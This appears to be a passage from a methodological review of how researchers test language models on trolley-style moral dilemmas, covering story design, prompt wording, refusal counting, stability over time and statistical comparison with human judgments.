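No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated OffTheRails on newer models. The closest in design, by Yang and colleagues, also fills templates automatically. It varies the numbers of people saved and sacrificed, a check that other studies could borrow. If a model's choices don't change even with the number of deaths, finding that they don't change with the victim's role means very little. In text, LLaMA 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one and cost ten, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten and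 cost one. With pictures, the rate stayed between 30% and 35% whatever the numbers were.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) used more careful rewrites but varied other features. It started from dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule, such as a rule against killing or breaking the law. GPT-4o then added one thing to each story: an explicit statement of the benefits, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person in need. GPT-4o had to keep the available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes the same, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. This left 302 base scenarios.

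They put these to 22 models and collected 60 answers per scenario, across three ways of asking and both orders of the options. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule when the story included one of the additions, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the additions shifted answers by 8 to 12 points.

The additions don't change the consequences, yet their effects are nearly as large as the gap between people's judgments of loop and loop weight. Differences in wording within a matched pair could therefore produce an apparent means effect or hide a real one, for example if the writer dwells on the victim's terror in the means version, or mentions twice in the side-effect version that five people will live.

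### Tidy stories

Snoswell and colleagues object to this way of testing for a more basic reason. They argue that in nearly all of the 69 papers, the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts for the model. They compare this to doing 99% of the work and then grading the model on the last 1%. The OffTheRails stories are an extreme case, since the statement that Noor "faces a moral dilemma" comes before the description of the dilemma.

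Tidy stories make it easier to test whether a model draws a particular distinction, because nobody can isolate the effect of one feature in a long, messy record where hundreds of things vary. A positive result from matched pairs can support a claim about the model's judgments, but not about its ability to recognize the cases where they apply. A model that objects to harm as a means in a six-sentence story might fail to recognize the same structure in a long email thread about staffing a hospital.

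### A worked example

The following example is the author's own, and nobody has yet tried it on people or models. It moves the problem to a flooded tunnel and crosses means or side effect with force or no force. This is the version with harm as a means and personal force:

> Water is flooding a tunnel and will soon drown the five workers inside. A gate will shut and save them if something heavier than 50 kilograms lands on a steel plate at the bottom of a shaft. Dana is standing on a narrow ledge above the shaft, behind a wheeled crate. A technician is standing between the crate and the edge, and cannot hear her. The crate and the technician each weigh 80 kilograms. Dana cannot climb past the crate. She can use **her arms** to push the crate towards the edge. If she does, the crate will push the technician off the ledge, and both will fall. **The technician will land on the plate, and the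 crate will miss it.** The fall will kill the technician. The gate will shut, and the five workers will survive. There is no other way to save them.

Only the words in bold change between versions:

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm as a side effect** | "a motor"; the crate lands on the plate and the technician misses it | "her arms"; the crate lands on the plate and the technician misses it |
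| **Harm as a means** | "a motor"; the technician lands on the plate and the crate misses it | "her arms"; the technician lands on the plate and the crate misses it |

The vanishing test classifies each row correctly. Without the technician, the crate would still hit the plate and the five would live in the side-effect versions, but in the means versions the crate would miss and the five would drown. Dana's own strength reaches the technician through a rigid object when she uses her arms, as Joe's does when he pushes with a pole, but not when she uses the motor.

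All four versions are the same length, and swapping "the technician" and "the crate" changes the victim's role without adding or removing a word. None contains the phrase "as a means to". Because all four contain "push", a reaction to a violent verb can't explain a difference between them. In every version, Dana stands in the same place and never touches the technician, who is safe at the start, goes over the edge in the same way and dies from the same fall. If a model judges acting on the victim to be worse than acting on the threat, that should therefore affect all four versions equally.

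Because the versions match so closely, a model could easily miss the swap, which makes the problem found by Schröder and colleagues more serious. In separate conversations, the model should answer two factual questions about each version. The first is whether the gate would have shut if the technician had not been there and the crate had fallen in the same way, and the second is whether Dana's own strength moved the crate. If it gets either one wrong, its verdict on that version is weak evidence of how it weighs the feature in question. A longer version could state the answer to the first question outright ("Without the technician, the gate would stay open"), but the match would be less close.

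Two more checks would catch unintended differences between the stories. People and models can rate how bad the technician's death is and how likely the plan is to work, and these ratings should be about the same for all four stories. The researcher can also change an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the crate, and report a means effect only if it is larger than the change in verdicts this causes.

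One story is not enough, even if it passes these checks. The same plot would work with a fire door in a warehouse or a coolant valve in a factory, as long as two things fall, one of them is a person, and only one of the two lands where it is needed. Each setting should have all four versions, so that versions can be compared within the same setting. A model may still match the story to the footbridge dilemma and reproduce the familiar rejection of the push, but it would then have to reject all four versions, because each sends someone over an edge to save five people.

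## Wording the question and counting refusals

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini approves of pulling the lever 93 percentage points more often than pushing the man when the prompt asks "Should I...?", but only 8 points more often when it asks whether the act is morally permissible. Other models refuse to answer in most of their runs, so their gap also depends on how researchers count refusals.

### A claim about reasoning models

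In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared two OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o replies directly, while o1-mini, a reasoning model, generates intermediate steps before it answers. Greene has argued that deliberation makes people more utilitarian, and Pfeffer and colleagues wanted to know whether the same is true of language models.

The researchers put each dilemma to each model 1,000 times. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then told the model to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt had the same form, and neither described the scenario. The non-answers were either outright refusals or replies that discussed the dilemma without choosing.

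| Model and case | Yes | No | Discussed without choosing | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, switch | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

The reasoning model answered yes far more often in both cases. Excluding outright refusals, the difference was close to 60 points each time. Pfeffer and colleagues call this "clear evidence" of a shift towards utilitarian answers, though they acknowledge they didn't vary the prompts.

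They also describe GPT-4o's answers on the switch as similar to people's survey answers. That is hard to reconcile with the human results reported earlier, in which 71% to 89% of people approved of the switch.

### The same dilemmas in four wordings

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Johannes Himmelreich repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini is not a reasoning model, while o3-mini and o3 are. (OpenAI had retired o1-mini.) He ran the original prompts 1,000 times per model and dilemma, then ran four wordings 100 times each:

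- **Original:** the prompts that Pfeffer and colleagues used.
- **Reversed:** the same, but with "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No".
- **Described:** the prompt tells the story instead of naming it, and still asks "Should I...?"
- **Permissible:** the prompt names the dilemma and asks whether the act is "morally permissible".

Each cell below gives the gap in percentage points, followed by the "yes" rates for the switch and the footbridge.

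| Model | Original | Reversed | Described | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 (14 − 0) | 14 (14 − 0) | 100 (100 − 0) | 99 (99 − 0) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 (100 − 7) | 88 (88 − 0) | 100 (100 − 0) | 8 (100 − 92) |
| o3-mini | 98 (100 − 2) | 98 (100 − 2) | 29 (100 − 71) | 47 (100 − 53) |
| o3 | 81 (86 − 5) | 88 (94 − 6) | 51 (94 − 43) | 88 (97 − 9) |

With 100 runs per cell, chance could move these gaps by about 11 points at most, so most of the changes are real. The ranking of the models also depends on the wording, since GPT-4o has the smallest gap with the original prompts and the largest with the permissibility question.

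The switch results don't support the claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o aren't reasoning models, yet GPT-4o-mini answered yes in at least 88% of runs with every wording, and GPT-4o did so in at least 99% of runs when the prompt described the story or asked about permissibility. The footbridge results are less clear. When the prompt described the story, the two reasoning models approved of pushing in 71% and 43% of runs, and the other two never did. But when it asked about permissibility, GPT-4o-mini approved more often than either reasoning model. Four models from one company are also too few to show that reasoning causes the difference.

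The described and permissibility prompts, as printed in the supplement, also leave out the request for the number of deaths. That request doesn't specify which choice the number refers to, and it conflicts with the instruction to answer *only* yes or no. Dropping it could explain some of the change in GPT-4o's answers. Himmelreich didn't test a described story with a permissibility question, which would be the closest match to the human studies.

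### Asking for advice or for a judgment

"Should I push the person off the bridge?" is a request for advice. Hauser and colleagues instead asked people to judge whether it was permissible for Frank to shove the man. Someone who thinks a bystander may turn the trolley, but doesn't have to, can consistently call turning it permissible without advising it. A model's "no" to "Should I?" therefore doesn't imply that the act is wrong.

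GPT-4o-mini's answers about the push, 7% for "should" and 92% for "permissible", could be consistent, since an act can be permissible without being something a person should do. But this distinction can't explain o3's answers. o3 advised pushing in 43% of runs when the prompt described the story, yet called the push permissible in only 9% when the prompt only named the story. Anything a person should do is presumably also permissible, so the gap probably came from whether the prompt described the story.

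A request for advice may also sound as if it comes from someone about to act. According to Himmelreich, 28 of o1-mini's replies to the footbridge prompt treated the user as a person in crisis and suggested mental health resources, while none of its replies to the switch prompt did. Such replies are sensible, but they don't show how the model judges harm as a means or harm by personal force. Because they occur only in the footbridge case, they can also distort the measured gap between the two cases.

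Changing one pronoun in the question, to "Should *you* pull the lever?", reduced GPT-4o's non-answers from 69% to 3%. With that wording, it answered "no" 59% of the time and "yes" 38% of the time.

Chatbots' advice is still worth testing because users tend to follow it even on moral questions, as *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) notes. But the results belong in a separate column from permissibility judgments.

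### What refusals do to the gap

In 100 runs with GPT-4o, the original switch prompt produced 14 yes answers, 17 no answers, 48 discussions of the dilemma without a choice, and 21 refusals. The approval rate is 14% across all runs, but 45% across the 31 runs with a yes or no answer.

Himmelreich concludes that the non-answers masked a utilitarian disposition. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation. If every non-answer had concealed a "yes", the "yes" rate would have been 83%, not the 100% that GPT-4o reached with the described story, so some clear "no" answers must also have changed. The 59% "no" rate for "Should you pull the lever?" also counts against a hidden "yes".

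There are at least three ways to handle non-answers. Himmelreich keeps them in separate categories. A researcher can also drop them and calculate approval from the remaining answers. *CORDA*, the benchmark that gave models rankings of moral priorities, instead scores any refusal as choosing the outcome that the scenario says will happen if nobody acts. It scores output that its software can't read the same way, so a badly formatted reply to the footbridge case counts as a decision to let five people die.

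If *y* is the share of all runs in which a model says yes, and *n* the share in which it gives no answer, then counting non-answers as inaction leaves approval at *y*, while dropping them raises it to *y* / (1 − *n*). If the model had answered every time, its approval would have been between *y* and *y* + *n*. The table applies this to the original prompts, with 1,000 runs per cell. The last column gives the smallest and largest gaps that would have been possible if every run had produced an answer.

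| Model | Gap if non-answers count as inaction | Gap among actual answers | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 42 | 57 | 31 to 69 |
| o1-mini (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 59 | 33 | 19 to 60 |
| GPT-4o (Himmelreich) | 30 | 59 | 26 to 79 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Himmelreich) | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| o3-mini (Himmelreich) | 97 | 70 | 8 to 97 |
| o3 (Himmelreich) | 77 | 78 | 24 to 90 |

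Of the two models that Pfeffer and colleagues tested, which one distinguishes the switch and footbridge cases more sharply depends on how non-answers are counted. It is o1-mini if non-answers count as inaction, and GPT-4o if they are excluded. GPT-4o avoided answering mostly on the switch and o1-mini mostly on the footbridge, so counting non-answers as inaction narrows GPT-4o's gap between the cases and widens o1-mini's.

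All the ranges are above zero, so these models approved less of the push than of the switch on the original prompts, whatever the missing answers would have been. The size of the difference is much less certain. For o3-mini it could be almost any size, because the model refused the footbridge question in 88.5% of runs.

*CORDA*'s rule would record o3-mini as declining to push 96.6% of the time, although it answered no in only 8.1% of runs. The rule makes sense for studying what would happen if a model controlled the lever, since a controller that refuses to act leaves the five to die. It makes less sense for studying permissibility judgments, because a refusal to discuss pushing someone off a bridge isn't a judgment that the push is impermissible.

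In *CORDA*'s results, all ten models pulled the lever in over 90% of runs, and nine chose inaction over pushing in more than half, so the gap for those nine is at least 40 points. The aversion to pushing held even when the prompt told the models to prioritize saving the most people. The paper doesn't give separate figures for pulling the lever and pushing without such instructions, so its default gap can't be compared with Himmelreich's.

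Refusals probably had little effect on most of these results, because nine of the ten models refused fewer than 2.6% of prompts across the benchmark. The tenth, gpt-oss-20b, refused 19.0%, so its inaction is harder to interpret.

### Deciding what counts as an answer

A study needs a rule for telling refusals from discussion. Many of GPT-4o's replies began with an apology for not being able to answer and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich followed Pfeffer and colleagues in counting these as discussion. A stricter rule that counts any reply with refusal language as a refusal reclassifies 299 of the 1,000 replies to the switch prompt and raises the refusal rate from 13.7% to 43.6%.

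The choice of rule doesn't change the "yes" and "no" counts, but it does change the approval rate if you drop only outright refusals, as Pfeffer and colleagues did in their figure. With the same replies, GPT-4o's approval of the switch would be 35% under the first rule and 54% under the stricter one.

Some non-answers were requests for clarification rather than refusals. The model asked which version of the trolley problem the user meant, which is a fair question when the prompt gives only a name. Describing the scenario in full should prevent these requests.

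Software can also miscount refusals. Himmelreich's program searched for phrases such as "I can't", but it did not recognise the curly apostrophes that o3 uses. The problem affected 134 replies before he corrected it.

Researchers often use a second language model to classify replies. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested this on 198 replies to ethical dilemmas that two people had already coded. GPT-4o-mini recognised support and opposition nearly as well as the human coders, but it never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal and instead assigned those replies a verdict.

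Huang (2026) had more success in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang asked models to state a decision in their own words, then had two models from different families classify each statement as one course of action, the other, or no clear commitment. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the statements, and every disagreement was about whether a statement contained a decision at all. A model therefore seems adequate for sorting yes from no, but people should check the replies that may be neither.

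### The pull of "yes" and "no"

In Himmelreich's tests, replacing "Yes or No" with "No or Yes" changed how often models refused to answer but hardly changed how often they approved of the push. On the footbridge, o3's refusals fell from 55% to 28% and its "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%. The same happened with o3-mini, whose refusals fell from 86% to 52%. A researcher who counted refusals as inaction, together with "no" answers, would have seen almost no effect.

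The wording of the options can matter more than their order. Himmelreich also asked whether the user should *not* pull the lever, with the options "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". GPT-4o-mini had recommended pulling it in every run of the original prompt, but chose "Yes, don't pull the lever" in 91% of runs of the reworded one. Its unanimous answers in the original switch case may partly reflect a bias toward "yes". This can't be the full explanation, because it answered "no" to most of the footbridge questions.

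Huang measured this kind of bias in ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas, none of them a trolley case. Huang asked each model in one conversation whether it approved of an act, and in a separate conversation whether it opposed the same act. A consistent respondent would answer yes to one question and no to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking off, tended to answer no to both. It scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering no to both and 0 means no bias, although some of its data were incomplete. Of this score, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position as the last option.

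Huang's results suggest that such a bias often won't cancel out when a researcher subtracts one approval rate from the other, because it was strongest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and disappeared where the model's view was firm. If a model firmly approves of the switch but is undecided about the push, a bias towards "no" would lower only its approval of the push. The gap would then grow for a reason unrelated to means or force.

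Asking the opposite question helps detect the problem but introduces another, because rejecting the claim that someone should not push is weaker than endorsing the push. Elkins and Chun scored both as endorsement, then had people read a sample of the replies. Of the 102 replies scored as endorsing an act, 39 did not endorse it, and 25 of those argued against it. All 39 errors came from negated or more complicated wordings. The nine replies to a plain "should" statement were all scored correctly.

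People's moral judgments also shift with the wording and order of questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) leaves open whether the effect is larger in models. These shifts are therefore not evidence that a model lacks moral judgment, but a single wording may measure that judgment badly.

### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich collected his main data on 5 March 2026 and tested the four wordings on 14 March. Both sessions included the original switch prompt, with the same version of GPT-4o and the same settings. The answer was yes in 30.3% of runs in the first session and 14% in the second, a drop that would be very unlikely by chance.

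Pfeffer and colleagues had used the same version too, so there are three sets of results for one prompt:

| Data collected | Yes, share of all runs | Non-answers | Yes, share of actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around late 2024 | 41.5% | 27.8% | 57% |
| 5 March 2026 | 30.3% | 49.0% | 59% |
| 14 March 2026 | 14% | 69% | 45% |

The first two columns of percentages change steadily, but the last one doesn't. Its final figure is based on only 31 answers, and the drop from 59% to 45% could easily be chance. The main change was in how often GPT-4o answered, and there is little evidence that the verdicts it gave changed.

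Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI altered a safety filter outside the model. He couldn't check, because he hadn't saved the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returns with each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. More runs on the first day wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the "yes" rate was between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of that session.

Huang's data suggest that verdicts can be much steadier than this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received identical prompts two weeks apart, 98.8% of its answers matched. Only 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers matched after 3 to 14 days, but its average verdict barely changed.

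Refusals were again less stable. Partway through the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two dilemmas about a vet. With thinking off, it refused nearly all of the 480 prompts asking it to rate the acts in those dilemmas, but it refused none with a fixed thinking budget. GPT-5.6 Luna answered every question about the vet. Reporting the date and exact settings is therefore even more important for results with many refusals than for other results.

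### What to fix in advance and what to report

A researcher who tries several wordings and coding rules can find a large gap or a small one in the same model. The main choices should therefore be in writing before the first run:

- **The question.** The prompt should tell the whole story and ask about a third person, as the human studies did. For the flooded tunnel in the previous section, that would be "Is it morally permissible for Dana to push the crate?" The sentence should be identical in all four versions.
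- **The checks on wording.** Half of the runs should list "no" first. A smaller set should ask whether the act is morally *forbidden*, which is the true opposite of "permissible", as "should not" is not the opposite of "should".
- **The coding rule.** It should say what happens to a reply that apologises and then discusses the dilemma, and to one that a program can't read. Two people should code a sample of the doubtful replies without knowing which version of the story produced them.
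- **The main measure.** The researcher should choose between all runs and actual answers as the basis for the headline gap. If the possible range includes zero, the result doesn't show which act the model judges worse.
- **The schedule.** All versions of a dilemma should run in the same session in a random order, so that a change in the service affects them equally. A second session some weeks later would show whether the result lasts.

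The published results should include the exact prompts, the model version, the settings, the dates and any configuration code the provider returns. They should also report how many responses to each version of each story said yes, said no, discussed the question without choosing, or refused. Himmelreich published these counts, so readers can recalculate his gaps under a rule he didn't use.

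## Estimating each effect and comparing it with the human one

The simplest way to estimate an effect is to take how often a model approves when a feature is present and subtract how often it approves when the feature is absent. This works well for matched pairs, but with a mixed collection of stories it can produce an apparent effect of harm as a means in a model that reacts only to personal force.

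### The difference in averages

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this method on stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Of these stories, 144 were about causation and 62, from four of the papers, were about moral permissibility. People in the US and UK gave 25 yes-or-no answers to each story. The researchers gave the same stories to language models including GPT-4, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and Claude v1.

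The moral stories had labels for five features: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it involved personal force, whether it was avoidable, whether the agent benefited, and whether the agent acted on the threat or on the victim. The main text says that two expert annotators labelled the stories. An appendix says that the labels came from the original papers, and that the annotators only marked the passages that supported them. The appendix is more specific and probably right. If so, the annotators' high agreement (0.84) is about which passages to mark and doesn't confirm the labels.

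For each feature, the calculation is:

effect = average approval of stories with the feature − average approval of stories without it

If *p*ₖ is the share of "yes" answers to story *k*, and there are *n*₁ stories with the feature and *n*₀ without it, then:

Δ = (1/*n*₁) Σ *p*ₖ (stories with the feature) − (1/*n*₀) Σ *p*ₖ (stories without it)

The paper calls this the average marginal component effect. (Its printed formula also sums over all the features, evidently by mistake, since that would give every feature the same effect.) For chat models, *p*ₖ was 1 for yes, 0 for no or 0.5 for "not sure", because Nie and colleagues collected one reply per story. They had tried collecting ten replies on a few stories and got the same answer every time.

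Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 judged harm by personal force to be worse, as humans do. No model clearly judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude v1 judged harm to be much more permissible when it would have happened anyway.

### How a force effect can pass for a means effect

In a constructed example, a model approves of 80% of acts without personal force and 40% of acts with it, whether or not the victim is a means. The test has ten stories in which the victim is a means and ten in which the victim is not, but personal force is more common in the means stories.

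| | Stories without force | Stories with force | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm as a side effect** | 8 | 2 | 72% |
| **Harm as a means** | 2 | 8 | 48% |

The difference in averages shows a means effect of 24 points, although the true effect is zero. The 24 points come from multiplying the force effect by the difference in how often force appears: 40 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 24. Collecting more answers would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

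The method therefore needs features that occur independently of one another. In the Moral Machine experiment, which used the same method, a computer combined the features at random. Nie and colleagues argue that taking stories from many papers should have a similar result, but acknowledge that their selection could have biased the estimates. The stories came from only four papers, and one of them probably supplied most of the labelled stories. For most of the features, the appendix lists 48 labelled passages, and their split between labels closely matches that of the 46 dilemmas in *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014), which were prepared for research on people.

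In that set, 16 of the 28 means dilemmas involve personal force (57%), compared with 7 of the 18 side-effect dilemmas (39%). A model with a 40-point aversion to force and no other preference would therefore show a false means effect of about 7 points. Because this bias makes the means effect look larger in a model averse to force, it can't explain why ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed no clear means effect.

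### Separating means, force and the interaction

A balanced design removes the false effect. If five of the ten stories in each row of the constructed example involved force, both rows would average 60% and the difference would be zero. The flooded-tunnel story is balanced because every setting has all four versions.

A balanced average can still mislead if the effect of means depends on force. A regression with an interaction term separates the two. Let *m* be 1 if the harm is a means and 0 otherwise, and let *f* be 1 if the agent uses personal force and 0 otherwise. Then:

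approval = *a* − M × *m* − F × *f* − I × *m* × *f*

M, F and I are the falls in approval defined earlier for the gap between switch and footbridge, and *a* is average approval when neither feature is present. Subtracting the averages for each combination of features gives all three. M is *a* minus the average for harm as a means without force, and F is *a* minus the average for harm as a side effect with force. I is the fall that force causes when the harm is a means, minus F.

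In the constructed example, this gives M = 0, F = 40 and I = 0, even though the stories are unbalanced.

The ratings that Christensen and colleagues collected show why the interaction matters. They asked 43 students in Spain to rate whether they would carry out the act in each dilemma, from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). In their "personal" dilemmas, the agent is directly involved in producing the harm, which is a somewhat broader criterion than the use of muscular force.

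| | Impersonal | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm as a side effect** | 4.773 | 4.326 |
| **Harm as a means** | 4.660 | 3.812 |

From these averages, M is 0.11, F is 0.45 and I is 0.40. The paper also reports an overall means effect of 0.31, which is M plus half of I. Without personal force, the fall was only 0.11 and not statistically significant, so the overall figure does not show a modest dislike of harm as a means across all the dilemmas. Averaging the 46 dilemmas directly, without allowing for their imbalance, would raise the overall estimate to about 0.42.

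Regression can't make up for a combination of features that the dilemmas lack. In an older set of dilemmas, which Christensen and colleagues revised, every personal dilemma used the victim as a means, so that set can provide only the sum of F and I, as the loop and footbridge cases do. Regression also can't correct for a feature that nobody has labelled, such as more graphic descriptions in the means stories.

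### Why MoCa and OffTheRails disagree

In OffTheRails, the benchmark of generated stories about mild harms, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave lower ratings when the harm was a means. MoCa found no clear preference in any model. Model version can't explain the difference for GPT-4, because both studies used the June 2023 snapshot. It could explain some of the difference for Claude, since MoCa tested an earlier version.

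The two results may not conflict. In MoCa, Nie and colleagues treat an effect as inconclusive if its 95% confidence interval includes zero, and their intervals must have been wide. With one yes-or-no answer to each of 48 stories, 30 of one kind and 18 of the other, a model that approved of half would have an interval of roughly 29 points either side of the estimate. MoCa would therefore usually have missed an effect as large as the 16-point human gap between loop and loop weight. OffTheRails averaged 20 ratings per item from GPT-4 and compared versions of the same scenarios. Both studies also found that models are more lenient when the harm is inevitable. That was the larger effect among people in OffTheRails, so it was easier to detect.

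Other differences between the studies could also matter. The dilemmas by Christensen and colleagues all involve killing. Nie and colleagues read a sample of explanations and found that Claude v1, ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to choose the same passive option whatever the circumstances. With yes-or-no answers, a model that rejects nearly every killing can't reject killing as a means much more often than killing as a side effect.

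MoCa may also have diluted the effect by averaging over stories in which only other people benefit and stories in which the agent's own life is at stake. In the ratings by Christensen and colleagues, using the victim as a means lowered willingness to act by 0.81 points in the first kind of story but raised it by 0.18 points in the second. The usual trolley cases are of the first kind.

The most serious challenge to the OffTheRails result is that models may have needed the hint in its wording, "As a means to". Nie and colleagues also asked an older model, text-davinci-002, to label passages from the moral stories. It labeled means and side effects correctly 58% of the time, but always choosing the more common label would have been correct 62.5% of the time. It did better on personal force, with 73% correct compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 may have been more capable, but it also confused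 means and side effects when it wrote stories for Fränken and colleagues.

A new experiment could distinguish between these explanations by changing one thing at a time in a single model.

| Possible explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit wording | Remove "As a means to" from the means stories, and add it to side-effect stories | Ratings rise without the phrase and fall with it, although the plots are unchanged |
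| Severity | Use the severe versions that Fränken and colleagues also generated | The means effect shrinks or disappears |
| Response scale | Ask for both ratings and yes-or-no answers to both sets of stories | Both sets show an effect in ratings, and neither does in yes-or-no answers |
| Low precision | Add many more stories of the MoCa kind | A means effect appears as the interval narrows |
| Choice of stories | Match the sets for self-benefit and avoidability | The two sets give similar effects |

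The experiment should also combine the changes, because the effect might appear only with both mild harms and a rating scale. Nie and colleagues released their data, so an easy first step would be to fit the regression above to their answers. If the 2023 snapshot is no longer available, the experiment could still show which of these choices matter for current models.

### Runs, respondents and scenarios

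A thousand runs of one prompt are not equivalent to a thousand respondents, because the runs all come from the same model given the same text, while people differ in upbringing, beliefs and how they read a story. The ten identical replies that Nie and colleagues collected gave no more information than one would have.

The percentages also mean different things for people and models. If 60% of people approve of an act, many people probably hold firm views on each side, whereas a model that approves in 60% of runs is close to undecided on that prompt. This makes standardized effects such as *d* hard to compare, because they divide the difference by the spread of the answers. A model's spread depends partly on the temperature setting, so lowering the temperature could increase *d* without making the model more averse to the act.

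*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) studies a related problem with using a model's answers to estimate what people think. In one of its illustrations, 40% of people would say yes, but the model says yes 60% of the time. Extra replies narrow the confidence interval around 60%, and from about 18 replies onwards it no longer includes the true human figure. More replies reduce random noise but don't change the difference between the model and people.

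Their method uses questions with known human answers to work out how many replies a researcher can take from a model before the intervals become misleadingly narrow. From this they estimate how many human respondents the model is equivalent to. GPT-4o was equivalent to about 58 respondents on American opinion questions, the most of the eight models tested. On predicting how school pupils would answer maths questions, all eight were equivalent to about 20 or fewer. These figures are for models answering as described people and don't carry over to moral dilemmas, but they make it hard to believe that a thousand runs could stand in for a thousand people.

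The number of scenarios usually limits a study more than the number of runs does. Suppose that the true means effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across settings, and that approval is close to 50%. The standard error here is the typical error in the estimated average effect.

| Settings | Runs of each version | Total replies, means and side-effect versions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
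| 8 | 100 | 1,600 | 4.3 points |
| 8 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 3.6 points |
| 32 | 100 | 6,400 | 2.2 points |

Ten times as many runs barely reduce the error, because they use the same eight settings. Using four times as many settings halves the error and takes far fewer replies than the second design. With only one setting, the researcher can't estimate how much the effect varies between settings, and the conclusion applies only to that story.

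Studies of people have this problem too. Christensen and colleagues' statistical tests treat the students, but not the dilemmas, as a sample from a larger population, and only seven dilemmas combine personal force with a side effect. Their results show that similar students would probably respond the same way to these dilemmas, but not that new dilemmas would produce the same pattern. Fränken and colleagues handled this better by using a mixed-effects regression, which allows for variation between test items as well as between people. For the flooded tunnel and its variants, a researcher could calculate M, F and I separately in each setting, then average each one across settings and use its spread to estimate the uncertainty.

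### Percentage points and log odds

Effects in percentage points are easy to understand, but they shrink near 0% and 100%, where many models' answers fall. For example, all five models that Madur tested called the switch case permissible.

Effects can instead be measured in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the approval rate. The human approval rates are 72% for loop weight and 56% for loop, a difference of 0.70 in log odds. A model that approved of loop weight 98% of the time and loop 96% of the time would show about the same difference in log odds. In percentage points, its means effect would be only 2 points, an eighth of the human one.

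If the model approves in every run of both stories, the difference in percentage points is zero and the log odds are infinite, so neither measure is much help. After 100 approvals in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as low as 97%, so the effect in log odds could be large in either direction. Adding half a run to each count makes the estimate finite, but as with the GPT-3.5 results, it then depends on the size of the correction. It is better to report that the effect is unmeasurable on the log-odds scale and to collect ratings instead.

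For the older models whose word probabilities were available, Nie and colleagues calculated the probability of "yes" directly instead of counting replies. This can distinguish a probability of 99.9% from one of 99.99%, which would take many thousands of runs by counting.

The choice of scale can also create or remove an interaction. Suppose that force reduces a model's log odds of approval by 2 in every story. If approval without force is 98% for a side effect and 88% for a means, force lowers these rates to about 87% and 50%. The falls of 11 and 38 points look like a strong interaction, but there is none in log odds. Anyone who claims that force matters more when the victim is a means should therefore state the scale, and the claim is much more convincing if it holds in both percentage points and log odds. Stretching or compressing the scale can't remove the interaction that Greene and colleagues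 found in people, because force slightly raised the average rating for side effects and lowered it for means.

### Same direction or same size

"The model judges harm as a means to be worse, as people do" could refer to the direction of the effect or its size, and a model can easily match people on one but not the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study of the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas in which larger models had broadly the same preferences as people, but in an exaggerated, almost deterministic form.

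A researcher can conclude that the model's effect has the same direction as the human one if the confidence interval for the model's effect lies entirely on the human side of zero. Showing that the effects are the same size is harder. The researcher must decide in advance how large a difference would be too small to matter, say 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference between model and people lies within that margin. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small study is likely to miss a real one.

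Suppose, using constructed numbers, that approval falls by 20, 5, −3, 30, 12, 0, 18 and 14 points in eight settings when the victim becomes a means. The average fall is 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 21, so the model's effect is in the same direction as the human one. If people who judged the same stories showed a fall of 16 points, give or take 4, the difference would be 4 points, with an interval from about −6 to 14. The effects could be the same size, or the human one could be several times larger. With this much variation between settings, a test would need at least 20 settings, and probably many more, for the interval to fit within the 5-point margin.

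The human figure has to come from people who answered the same question about the same stories on the same response scale. Comparing results from a flooded-tunnel story with the 16-point gap that Hauser and colleagues found using a looped track would mix differences between the stories with differences between models and people. M, F and I also need separate comparisons, because a model can match the total human gap without matching its parts.

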